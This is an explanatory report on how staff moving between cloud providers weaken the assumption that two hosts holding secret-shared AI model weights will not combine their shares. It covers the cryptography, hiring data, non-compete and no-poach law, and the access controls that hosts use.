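# Staff who move between cloud providers and keep knowledge or access

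## What makes two hosts independent, and where their staff come in

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Many developers run their models on rented computers. A host is a company whose computers store or run another party's model or data. The biggest hosts are the hyperscalers, general cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and mainly rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

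Running a model on rented machines can expose its weights to the host's administrators. They control the machines, which ordinarily need the weights in readable form to compute with them, so encrypting the file on disk gives only limited protection. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Silent Guardians*, give the example of a hospital that has built a diagnostic model and hesitates to hand it to a cloud provider. They propose dividing the model between two hosts so that neither piece is useful alone. This protection depends on keeping the pieces apart, and such designs mostly don't address what happens to that separation when engineers move from one cloud company to another.

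A model owner has other ways to keep a host's staff out. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a single host compute on data that it cannot decrypt, but Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, estimate that it takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as splitting, or more. Secure enclaves, areas of a chip that even the machine's operating system cannot read, are much faster, but researchers have repeatedly broken them.

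Splitting also adds heavy overhead, mainly in network traffic, and Liu and colleagues describe its adoption for heavy workloads as limited. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a protocol for running transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on two servers. By default, the model's weights are public and only the user's input is secret, though the protocol also works with layers whose weights the owner has split. Splitting a large model's weights between two clouds therefore seems possible but uncommon.

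### Splitting a number in two

Secret sharing means splitting a secret into pieces, called shares, so that too few pieces reveal nothing about it. The additive version for two hosts needs only addition with wrap-around. Fix a whole number q larger than any secret, and let "mod q" mean the remainder after division by q. To split a secret s, the owner draws a at random from 0 to q − 1, with every value equally likely, and picks b from the same range so that

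s = a + b mod q.

Host 1 gets a and host 2 gets b. Suppose q = 101 and the weight s is 42. If the draw gives a = 17, then b = 25. Someone who reads only the 17 learns nothing about the weight, because 17 was equally likely to come up whatever the weight was, and each of the 101 possible weights goes with exactly one value of b. If the weight were 90, for example, host 2's share would be 73. If it were 3, the share would be 87, since 17 + 87 = 104, which is 3 modulo 101. The same is true of someone who reads only the 25, but anyone who reads both shares can recover the weight by adding them modulo 101.

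Real weights are fractions, so an owner would first scale them to whole numbers, as *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does with the numerical descriptions of documents in its search system. Each weight also needs its own fresh random *a*. If the owner had used 17 for two weights, a reader at host 2 could subtract one share from the other and get the exact difference between the weights. *FuseFSS* bans the reuse of its random masks for the same reason.

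The hosts can compute without recombining the shares. Each host adds its own shares locally. To multiply, the two hosts have to exchange data in the usual protocols, and this exchange creates the network traffic. Li and Zhang's design is unusual because the two hosts never communicate, but it handles only decision trees.

Cryptographers state the guarantee as t-privacy. A scheme is t-private if, for every group of at most t hosts, the shares that the group holds follow the same probability distribution whatever the secret is:

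Pr[group's shares = v | secret = s] = Pr[group's shares = v | secret = s′] for all v, s and s′.

The example has two hosts and t = 1. Li and Zhang state the property more loosely, requiring only that t servers cannot reconstruct the secret and t + 1 can. A scheme could meet that requirement and still leak part of the secret. If 42 is split into its digits, with 4 going to host 1 and 2 to host 2, neither share is enough to recover the number, but anyone who reads the 4 has narrowed 101 possibilities to ten.

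### What "non-colluding" means

With t = 1, the guarantee ends once one party holds both shares. Two-host designs therefore assume that the hosts will not combine their shares, which is called the non-collusion assumption. *MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states it as a rule that the two servers disclose nothing to each other beyond what the protocol requires.

The most careful definition comes from an older paper, *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011). The standard model of secure computation has a single adversary who controls all the corrupted parties and sees everything they see. The paper instead allows for several adversaries who "do not share any state". Each one controls a single party and sees only that party's data, and the paper defines security separately for each adversary's view. Independent adversaries send each other no "non-protocol"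 messages, which are messages sent before the protocol starts or after it ends.

This is a demanding condition. If a new hire brings a file, a password or useful knowledge from host 1 to host 2, that amounts to a non-protocol message. It breaks the assumption even if neither company was involved, because the definition doesn't mention companies or their motives. Kamara and colleagues also fix the set of corrupted parties before the protocol begins, so their model doesn't cover someone who reads host 1's share this year and host 2's share next year (cryptographers call such an attacker a mobile adversary).

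### The commercial defence

Why would anyone believe that two real hosts meet this condition? The usual answer is about business:

1. The two hosts are separate firms, and often competitors.
2. A firm that leaked its share would lose customers or face legal penalties.
3. So neither firm will leak.
4. So nobody holds both shares.

Deng and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. If host 1 reveals its share to host 2, host 2 has evidence of a data leak, can invoke privacy law against host 1 and can try to take its customers. Host 2 faces the same threat, so "for the sake of their respective commercial interests, the two servers will not collude". *SOCI+* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) made nearly the same argument a year earlier, and *Pura* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats it for face recognition, where rival providers "have no incentive to collude". The three papers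 share several authors, so they are better treated as one argument than as three separate judgements.

Li and Zhang name AWS and Azure as a suitable pair of hosts and call collusion between them "unlikely in practice". Ming and colleagues borrow their defence from Kamara and colleagues, who say that law, cost, physical barriers or "conflicting business interests" may prevent collusion. Ming and colleagues present this as a statement by Microsoft, but it is a remark in a Microsoft Research paper, where it motivates a definition and is not supported by data on actual firms.

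The argument is reasonable as a claim about company policy. A hyperscaler's board seems unlikely to approve a plan to pool a customer's shares with a competitor. Liu and colleagues also expect that the damage to a hyperscaler's reputation would probably outweigh the value of the stolen data. That may not hold for the weights of a very valuable model, or for a small neocloud with few other customers to lose, but steps 1 to 3 seem mostly sound for large firms.

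Li and Zhang add that, as a practical precaution, the owner need not tell either cloud about the other. That would hinder a curious employee as well as a curious firm, since neither would know where to look for the second share. This secrecy is harder to arrange in protocols where the two hosts must exchange data for every multiplication.

In *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood concede that no technical protocol measure can currently guarantee that two entities are not colluding. More relevant here, they add that even if the two never collude directly, both may reveal information to other parties, and nobody can guarantee that those parties won't combine it. They say that contracts, audits and splitting the data among more parties reduce the risk. They have other organisations in mind, but an employee who leaves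 is also another party.

### From firms to people

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Steps 1 to 3 are about what firms decide to do, and step 4 is about what any human being is able to read. Let A1 be the set of people able to read share a, and A2 the set of people able to read share b. For step 4 to hold, the two sets must at the very least have no member in common:

A1 ∩ A2 = ∅.

Separate ownership does not deliver this. Two firms with entirely different shareholders can use the same contractor, or hire from each other.

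An employee's interests also differ from the employer's, so the deterrent that Deng and colleagues describe for firms only partly applies to individuals. An engineer who takes a share from host 1 to a new job at host 2 does not suffer when host 1 loses customers. Host 2's management may never learn of it, and then no rival has evidence to take to court. Legal penalties can apply to individuals, so that part of the deterrent remains, provided that somebody finds out. But the firm's calculation does not include what the engineer hopes to gain, whether that is money or settling a grudge.

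A person with access at both hosts can make them less independent without having any motive to attack them. One reason Kamara and colleagues give for expecting non-collusion is that independent attackers may lack the capacity or opportunity to compromise the same system. The person's access provides that opportunity, because an outside attacker who steals their passwords can get into both hosts.

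A1 and A2 are also larger than they look. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) notes that many academic papers assume non-colluding servers, and considers a developer who tries to set some up by renting virtual machines from different cloud providers and putting one share of each secret on each machine. The developer still administers all the machines, so an attacker who steals the developer's credentials can recover every secret, no matter how many clouds are used. The paper suggests that the servers would be closer to independent if different organisations administered them, each on a different cloud.

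Running a service across two hosts puts their staff in touch with each other. Firefox runs one of the two servers for its browser's usage statistics, and the Internet Security Research Group, a public-benefit corporation, runs the other. When the group set out to act as the second party for other organisations, staff had to debug and test across organisations that had no common release process. Through such work, engineers at two supposedly separate hosts may come to know each other rather well.

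*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a security company, defines a trust domain as a boundary within which an analyst treats compromise, administration, update authority, key ownership or organisational control as shared. A domain need not coincide with a company or a location. Wu, Wang and Zhang then look for the smallest group of domains that can bring about a given action. If the action is reading both shares, the smallest group by ownership is the two firms acting together. But if someone belongs to both A1 and A2, the smallest group is that one person.

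Of the papers on splitting, *Fast Networks* comes closest to stating the condition for independence in terms of people. Some deployments put every party under one administrator, or in separate accounts in one datacentre. Liu and colleagues hold that this is not distributed trust at all. If both parties are in the same cloud datacentre, a malicious employee of the provider could see both parties' memory and defeat the cryptography entirely. Customers who trust one provider that much could just as well let it do the whole computation.

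Liu and colleagues' own proposal has two large providers build small datacentres near each other, for instance on the same city block, with fast cables between the buildings and "disjoint sets of employees" running the machines and guarding the doors. This is nearly the condition A1 ∩ A2 = ∅. They suggest that hyperscalers could offer this arrangement to banks and hospitals, but their reason for trusting the providers is again that collusion would be bad for business. The two staff lists may also have no names in common on a given day and still overlap over time. An engineer on the first list in March can be on the second in September, and a share they kept from the first provider will still combine with the second provider's share unless the owner has replaced both in the meantime (a step called share refresh).

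Some people with access may work for neither host. Liu and colleagues consider a cheaper arrangement in which each party installs its own servers in rented space in the same building. The landlord then has physical access to both sets of machines and could, for example, add hardware that snoops on their memory. They suggest tamper-proof cages, which nobody has yet designed for this purpose, or a hired guard company. If both parties hired the same guards, those guards would have access to both sets of machines.

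Technical measures can make A1 and A2 smaller. Dauterman and colleagues propose running the code at each party inside secure enclaves from different manufacturers, with a public log where users can check what code is running. An administrator would then have to break the enclave to read the machine's memory. The researchers acknowledge that this gives only limited protection against a developer who is the attacker and can still push updates. Enclaves therefore reduce A1 to a much smaller group, the people who can break one or slip something into its code.

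Even if A1 and A2 have no common member, the two hosts may not be independent, because someone in A1 can pass what they have to someone in A2. A mover, meaning a person who leaves one host, lab or provider to work for another, may still have working credentials at the old employer, and then belongs to both sets whatever the staff lists show. Movers may also have copied the share itself, or keys and documents that lead to it. Remembered knowledge seems a weaker link between hosts, since nobody memorises billions of random numbers, but a mover can remember how the old host's systems work and where they are weak. The 2019 breach of the bank Capital One by a former AWS engineer is often cited as proof of how valuable such knowledge is. A person with simultaneous jobs at two hosts may be in both sets without keeping or copying anything. Former colleagues with personal ties can pass a share from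 one host to the other even when nobody is in both sets.

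## How often staff move between cloud providers and AI labs, and what the law lets employers forbid

Two numbers describe the movement of staff between a pair of hosts. The flow is how many people leave host 1 for host 2 in a year. The stock is how many people now at host 2 used to work at host 1. A password that host 1 failed to revoke is probably most dangerous soon after its holder leaves, so the risk from lingering credentials (passwords, keys or sessions that still work when they shouldn't) depends mostly on the flow. Memories and friendships last longer, so the risk from them depends on the stock.

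A small flow can build up a large stock. If f people arrive from host 1 each year, and a fraction d of the earlier arrivals leaves host 2 each year, the stock after n years is

S(n) = (1 − d) × S(n − 1) + f,

which levels off at f/d. With 20 arrivals a year and d at 15%, host 2 would employ about 74 former host 1 staff after five years, and eventually about 133. The 20 is an invented figure, because neither cloud providers nor data firms seem to publish the flow of operations staff between any two clouds.

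### What the data cover

The best recent figures cover AI researchers and engineers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information and counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a catch-all title at AI labs. Of the people who had left Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in the previous 12 months, 60% went to three rivals, with 25% joining Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI.

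Zeki also compared hires with departures. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A ratio alone doesn't give the number of departures, but a ratio and a growth rate together do. If headcount grows by a fraction g in a year, and the company hires r people for each one who leaves, then departures as a fraction of the starting headcount are

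g / (r − 1).

Nolan gives annual growth in research and engineering staff of roughly 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Combined with the ratios, these rates would put yearly departures at about 21% of starting headcount at OpenAI and 7% at Anthropic. The estimates are rough because the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone.

A second dataset gives a similar range. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) tracks over 650 million professionals and 80 million organisations. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire put retention among people hired over the last two years at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. If retention here means the share of hires who stay for two years, OpenAI was losing about 18% of them a year and Anthropic about 11%.

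SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. The direction matters little when a secret is split between two employers, because a move either way can bring the shares together. The ratios also don't show how many people moved.

A public profile typically gives an employer, a job title and some dates. It doesn't show which systems the person could log in to or when those logins stopped working, which is what a model owner would most want to know. Two people can share the title "member of technical staff" even if one had administrator rights over thousands of servers and the other had none. A profile that lists only "Google" may not show whether the person worked on the cloud business or the search engine.

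Zeki's method probably also misses many of the people with the most access. Its list of roles doesn't name site reliability engineers, network engineers or data-centre technicians, who look after the servers on which a host would keep its share. Zeki also excludes managers and executives. Company filings don't supply the missing data, since they usually give headcounts without saying where leavers went. The figures are decent evidence that technical staff in AI change employers often, and mostly for competitors, but weak evidence about how many people move from A1 to A2, the sets of people able to read each share. Estimating that number requires further assumptions about privileges.

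### Named moves among infrastructure staff

The largest documented group of hires in 2026 moved from Google's data centres to Anthropic. Construction Digital's *Why has Anthropic Hired Google Leader in Data Centre Push?* names eight former Google employees in Anthropic's energy and data-centre teams, though it describes one of them only as believed to have joined. The eight include Sana Ouji, who worked on energy investments for Google's data centres, and Brett Rogers, who led data-centre construction. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* that Google's head of data-centre design also moved to Anthropic in October 2026.

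Most of these people worked on power, buildings and electrical systems, and may never have been able to read a customer's data. Peter Sarossy and Zach Miller have jobs closer to the machines. Sarossy, who spent 20 years at Google, joined Anthropic in January as a data-centre security engineer. Miller became its data-centre operations manager after 17 years at Google. Their former access privileges at Google are not public. Nothing in the coverage suggests that any of the eight kept access or took files.

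More senior people have made similar moves. Amir Salek, who ran Google's business in TPUs (its own AI chips) until 2022, joined Anthropic's compute team in August 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). He had left Google four years earlier, so his move is a poor example of someone carrying fresh access to a new job. Eric Boyd moved more directly, leaving Microsoft in April to lead Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026). Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, describes Boyd as Microsoft's president of AI platform. That job included running the computing on Azure that served models from both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

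In these cases the new employer is also a customer of the old one. Anthropic signed a deal with Google in October 2025 for more than a gigawatt of cloud capacity and up to a million TPUs, Construction Digital reports, and agreed in April 2026 to take another 3.5 gigawatts through Google and the chip company Broadcom. Google is also guarantor for a data centre in Louisiana, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure*. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, according to the company's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*.

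A commercial relationship like this gives former colleagues ordinary reasons to keep talking. A mover may also receive a new, legitimate customer account on the old employer's cloud. That account should give access only to the customer's own data, but it makes the rule "nobody who has left should be able to log in" harder to apply.

These well-publicised moves matter less for the non-collusion assumption than they seem to, though, because Anthropic is a model owner and already has its own weights in full. A Google engineer who joins Anthropic doesn't bring two shares together, as one who joined a second host would. That would change if Anthropic also stored shares for other developers in its new data centres.

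Moves from host to host are more relevant, and Oracle is the clearest example. It built its current cloud in Seattle, near Amazon and Microsoft, with a team that included many former AWS engineers. One of them, Clay Magouyrk, joined from AWS in 2014 and became one of Oracle's two chief executives in 2025. Neoclouds also recruit from hyperscalers. CoreWeave hired its head of engineering, Chen Goldberg, from Google Cloud in 2024. A model owner who put one share on AWS and the other on Oracle would be using two separately owned firms, but Oracle got much of its early engineering knowledge from AWS. Most of the AWS engineers who joined Oracle's early team left AWS years ago. They add to the number of people who have worked at both firms, and so to the risk from what people remember and whom they know, but they probably have little bearing on the risk from unrevoked passwords.

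### Non-competes in California and Washington

Employers can stop such moves most directly with a non-compete, a contract term that bars a worker from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. This option has almost disappeared in the places where most of these firms are based.

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters in California, which has voided nearly all non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 the state's law has also covered agreements that workers signed in other states. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban non-competes, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026).

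Washington State, home to Amazon and Microsoft, still allows non-competes for well-paid staff. In 2026, employers can enforce them only against employees who earn more than $126,858.83 a year and independent contractors who earn more than $317,147.09, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Non-Compete Agreements*. The employer must disclose the terms in writing by the time the worker accepts the job. If it lays the worker off, it must pay their base salary, minus any earnings from other work, for as long as it enforces the non-compete. Courts presume that a non-compete longer than 18 months is unreasonable. Many experienced cloud engineers in Seattle earn well above the employee threshold, so for now the law leaves Amazon and Microsoft fairly free to hold them to non-competes.

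Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026), which the governor signed in March, makes every non-compete void from June 30, 2027, regardless of when it was signed. Employers must make reasonable efforts by October 1, 2027 to tell current and former workers whose non-competes have not expired that the agreements are void. An employer that even threatens to enforce one owes the worker actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. The old rules still apply to lawsuits that begin before June 30, 2027.

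The new law also treats as a non-compete any term that makes a person who takes lawful work give up a "right, benefit, or compensation", so an employer could not, for example, cancel a departing employee's shares for joining a rival. Confidentiality agreements and promises not to use trade secrets remain valid, and employers can still sue over stolen secrets. They can also forbid departing staff to recruit former colleagues. These terms restrict what staff do at the new employer but don't delay their move.

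The US has no federal ban on non-compete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, adopted a ban in 2024 that would have covered an estimated 30 million workers, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect. The agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the agency's chairman called the rule's illegality "patently obvious" but promised to pursue abusive non-competes case by case. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the rule's text from the federal code on February 12, 2026. State law therefore decides most cases, and it varies. In New Jersey, where CoreWeave is based, courts can still enforce a reasonable non-compete.

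### Amazon's lawsuits and DeepMind's paid leave

Amazon has used its non-competes against people who joined Google Cloud. In 2012 it sued Daniel Powers, a vice-president who had sold AWS's services and left to do similar work at Google. Powers had agreed to an 18-month restriction. A federal judge in Seattle refused to enforce the general ban on working for a competitor, but barred him from dealing with certain Amazon customers for nine months after he left Amazon.

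Amazon brought further cases over a partnerships manager in 2014, a sales executive in 2019 and a marketing executive in 2020, all of whom had gone to Google Cloud. None of the four had a job running servers. The suits were about customer relationships and business plans, which cost a company money when a senior salesperson leaves. An engineer who could read a customer's share might worry that customer far more but have no particular commercial importance to Amazon. A model owner therefore can't assume that a host will sue over the moves that endanger a split secret, even where the law allows it.

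Some employers instead pay departing staff to wait before joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers to a year, and paid them throughout. Fortune also lists "strict noncompetes" among the tools that Anthropic's rivals were using to keep researchers. English courts will enforce a restriction if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest. California's courts generally won't, so Google can hold back a researcher in London but not one doing the same work in Mountain View. The new Washington law probably also rules out compulsory paid waiting after a job ends, since it has no exception for paid restrictions. An employer could still offer money to anyone who chooses to take a break.

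The DeepMind arrangement reportedly covers AI researchers, whose ideas could help a competitor within months. No comparable scheme for staff who operate cloud servers seems to be public. Such a scheme would be expensive for a cloud provider with thousands of such staff, and most of the benefit would go to its customers.

### Could a model owner forbid two hosts to hire from each other?

If employers can't bind their workers, a model owner might try to have each host promise in its contract not to hire from the other. Competition law makes this risky, at least in the United States.

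In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Google, Apple, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. The companies settled and promised not to make such agreements for five years. In a private lawsuit over the same conduct, Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe later paid workers $415 million. The government settlement still allowed the companies to agree not to solicit each other's staff where this was reasonably necessary to a legitimate contract, such as one for services or joint development, as long as they put the term in writing and limited it to the employees and period the contract involved.

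According to Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, antitrust agencies first signalled in 2016 guidelines that they would treat no-poach agreements as illegal in themselves, with no need to prove harm, and would prosecute them as crimes. The Department of Justice began bringing criminal charges in 2020, but most of those prosecutions ended without convictions.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Guidelines on Business Practices* announced new guidelines in January 2025. They list no-poach and no-hire agreements among the practices that may break the law. According to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Release Guidelines on Business Practices*, two companies can compete for workers even while they collaborate on something else, for example in a joint venture. Hosts that run a split-secret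 protocol together would be in that position.

The standing of these guidelines is uncertain. The two Republican members of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented when the agency issued them, and Ferguson became its chairman soon afterwards. The Department of Justice now keeps its announcement of them in an archive of possibly outdated material. In early 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that neither agency had formally withdrawn the guidelines, but warned companies to be careful about relying on them.

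Enforcement under Ferguson suggests that the change of administration hasn't made no-hire clauses safe. In December 2025 the FTC acted against Adamas, a building-services contractor, over its no-hire agreements, and made the order final on February 12, 2026. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, counts two earlier actions of the same type, against Planned Building Services and Guardian. The clauses were ordinary terms in service contracts, and The Employer Handbook's *The FTC Continues Cracking Down on No-Hire Agreements* notes that such terms have been in vendor agreements for years and drawn little attention. Business Law Today's *Labor Markets* expects the agency to keep policing them.

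The contractors' clauses restricted a customer from hiring its supplier's workers, whereas a model owner would be a customer trying to stop two suppliers from hiring each other's workers. That may be worse for the owner, because if AWS and Google each promised not to hire from the other, and each knew of the other's promise, the result would look a lot like the 2010 agreements, only arranged through a customer.

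The owner does have a defence, because US courts judge a restriction more leniently when it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld a travelling-nurse agency's promise not to solicit another agency's staff, because the two were working together to supply hospitals. The owner could argue that the split protects nothing unless different people run each half. This argument seems fair for a clause that covers the few dozen administrators of the machines in question and lasts as long as the contract. It would be very hard to use it to justify a ban on all hiring between two companies with tens of thousands of engineers, most of whom will never have access to the share.

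Even if it is lawful, a clause that forbids AWS to hire from Google lets anyone who reads the contract infer that Google probably holds the other share. This defeats Li and Zhang's precaution of keeping the two clouds unaware of each other.

### Mobility against cooling-off periods

Washington's legislature justified its ban on non-competes by citing what it called clear evidence that they hold down wages, even for workers who haven't signed one, and hinder innovation and new businesses. The best support from this industry may come from Hawaii, which banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that the ban raised job mobility by about 11% and new hires' pay by about 4%. An estimate from one small state may not carry over to Seattle, but it suggests that non-competes prevent some job moves and lower workers' pay.

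Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026) warns of a "greater risk of theft of intellectual property" once the ban takes effect. The firm advises businesses and gives no figures to support this prediction. The legislature replies that companies have "more specific and effective legal means" to protect their secrets. That is reasonable when somebody discovers the theft, but it helps less with a copied share, because the theft may leave no visible sign at either host.

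How much would a cooling-off period, meaning a compulsory gap between jobs, do for a split secret? It would help with some of the ways in which a mover can link two hosts and not with others:

- With a lingering credential, a gap gives the old host more time to notice and revoke it. But a host should be able to do that within hours, and one that takes six months has a problem that a gap won't cure.
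- With a copied share, the gap helps only if the owner replaces both shares before the mover starts at host 2. Once the owner can do that, replacing them more often would achieve the same thing without keeping anybody out of work.
- With remembered knowledge, a gap is more useful, since systems change and details go out of date. A general understanding of how a cloud is built probably outlasts any leave that an employer would pay for.
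- With friendships, or with people who hold two jobs at once, it does almost nothing.

So the security case for long gaps between jobs seems fairly weak, at least for a model owner who can replace shares on a schedule. The gaps help mostly by slowing the spread of knowledge. They also lower pay for many engineers who pose no threat, and smaller providers lose any good security practice those engineers would have brought.

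A rule narrower than a ban on hiring would provide much of the benefit. The owner could let the hosts hire whomever they like, but bar anyone who has worked for another cloud provider in the past year from administering the machines that hold the share. This clause restricts only what people do in their new job, not whether they can take it, and it doesn't need to name the second host. It also looks easier to defend under competition law than a hiring ban, though it appears to be untested in court. A hyperscaler could probably find enough administrators who qualify, but a young neocloud that has hired most of its senior engineers from larger clouds might have almost nobody left to run the machines.

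## One person with access at two hosts, one after the other

Staff who move between hosts threaten a split secret only if some of them could read a share. Most never could, so the risk comes from those who run the servers and storage, and some hosts have tried to block even their access.

### Who inside a host can read a share

A cloud server usually runs virtual machines for several customers, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. On an ordinary server, an administrator who controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Whenever the host is computing with a share, that share is in the memory.

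AWS designed Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, to remove this power. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, whatever their rank. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. As a result, they can't debug rare faults on the live machine and have to reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware.

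AWS asked the security firm NCC Group to review the Nitro System's design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, found no gap that would undermine AWS's claims, including the claim that no employee can put code directly onto a server. However, they relied on interviews with Nitro engineers and AWS's own documents, and ran no hands-on tests. They left out physical security and the hypervisor's code, and said they couldn't vouch that the running system matches the design. They also noted that customers can still choose unencrypted storage volumes, which AWS's claim about stored data doesn't cover.

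AWS has since done more work on the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a mathematical proof that the component controlling access to virtual machines' memory keeps each machine's data private. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. So far the component is available on servers with Graviton5, AWS's general-purpose processor, but large models mostly run on GPUs.

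Microsoft and Google let staff access customer data only with temporary permission. Microsoft gives its engineers no standing access to customer content, so they must request it when a job requires it. If a request on Azure directly involves a customer's data, Microsoft asks the customer to approve it through a feature called Customer Lockbox. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft can bypass this feature in emergencies or for legal reasons. Google Cloud restricts access by role and requires approval from several people, but it acknowledges that staff acting as privileged administrators can access customer data.

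Temporary permission makes it harder to say who belongs to A1, the set of people able to read share *a*. The set may be empty on a given afternoon, but over a year dozens of engineers might each have access for a few hours. A model owner worried about movers should count everyone who had access at any point, because a few hours may be enough to copy something.

A thief doesn't need an accomplice to get past multi-person approval, which AWS also requires for sensitive operations, because the approver only has to believe the request. An engineer sent to fix a real fault will get approval from an honest approver and can then misuse the session. Someone who checks the logs afterwards may find the misuse.

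### Encrypted memory and the people who can touch the machine

Confidential computing, the current form of secure enclaves, uses hardware to take administrators out of A1. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. It also signs a record of the software it loaded, which the owner can check before sending the share (called attestation). NVIDIA has extended the protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as covering model weights in the processor, in the GPU and on the links between them.

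According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the design does not trust cloud employees with full control of the hypervisor or technicians who handle machines that are switched off. But it trusts whoever physically hosts the running machine not to attack the chips, and in most clouds that host is the cloud company itself.

In an attack called *TEE.fail*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that this let them extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems, as well as the attestation keys that NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on. *CloakLM* (2026) says that someone with physical access may be able to recover weights from a GPU's own memory even with that protection switched on.

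Attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is, either. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator could run the workload on hardware in their possession and still produce a valid record. It proposes checking that record against a second one signed by the cloud provider, so the owner at least knows whose building the machine is in.

If both hosts use confidential computing, the owner should worry less about software engineers who change jobs and more about data-centre technicians. Few technicians could carry out such an attack unnoticed, and they would need to do it at both hosts.

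### Bare metal

Neoclouds often rent out whole servers with no hypervisor, which is called bare metal. CoreWeave does this, and separates its customers with small computers built into each server's network card. According to CoreWeave's *Support access management*, staff can request a login on the physical server, typically through an account that can take full administrator rights. Someone with those rights can usually read everything in the server's memory, unless confidential computing protects it.

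CoreWeave says its employees have no standing access to customers' environments, and by default an approved login expires after eight hours. It also logs the commands that staff run. But customers have a say in each login only if they ask for that feature. An owner who keeps a share there should probably ask for it, though a customer may find it hard to judge whether a network fault requires administrator rights.

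Other providers are much less careful. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on clusters from 25 GPU providers between April and July 2026. On one cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave administrator access to every machine without a password. Anyone who had copied it would have been in A1. On another provider's cluster, the testers ran code inside a second customer's account (they controlled both), so A1 could have included other customers there.

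Nanos and colleagues also report that the leading AI labs choose bare metal and generally give the operator only read access to its own systems. Bare metal can therefore be safer than a badly run virtual machine if the customer has the skill to lock the provider out. A smaller developer that takes the default settings may have far more people in A1 than it would at a hyperscaler.

### The mobile adversary

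Suppose an engineer at host 1 gets one of these temporary logins in March and copies the share *a* = 17 from the earlier example. In September the engineer, now working at host 2, gets a similar login and reads *b* = 25. Adding the two shares gives the secret weight, 42. A daily check of the two access lists would have found no overlap.

Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung described this type of attacker in 1991, with computer viruses in mind. The model limits how fast the attacker can compromise parties, compared with how fast the parties can "reboot" into a clean state, but it doesn't limit how many the attacker compromises in total (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, 2013).

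*Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* (Hemenway Falk, Noble and Rabin) uses a model that divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the attacker can corrupt up to t of the n parties and learn everything they hold. In the next epoch, the attacker can choose a different group and keep what the earlier ones revealed. With two hosts and t = 1, the attacker can corrupt one host per epoch and collect both shares in two epochs. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) gives the same warning about services that run for years with unchanged shares.

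A mover fits this model fairly well. Offboarding, the steps an employer takes to end a leaver's access and recover its property, corresponds to the reboot. It can remove the person from host 1's machines, but it can't remove a copy that host 1 doesn't know about. The difference in speed favours the owner. A virus can spread to a new machine in seconds, while an engineer has to find a job at host 2 and then get access to the right system, which will usually take weeks or months.

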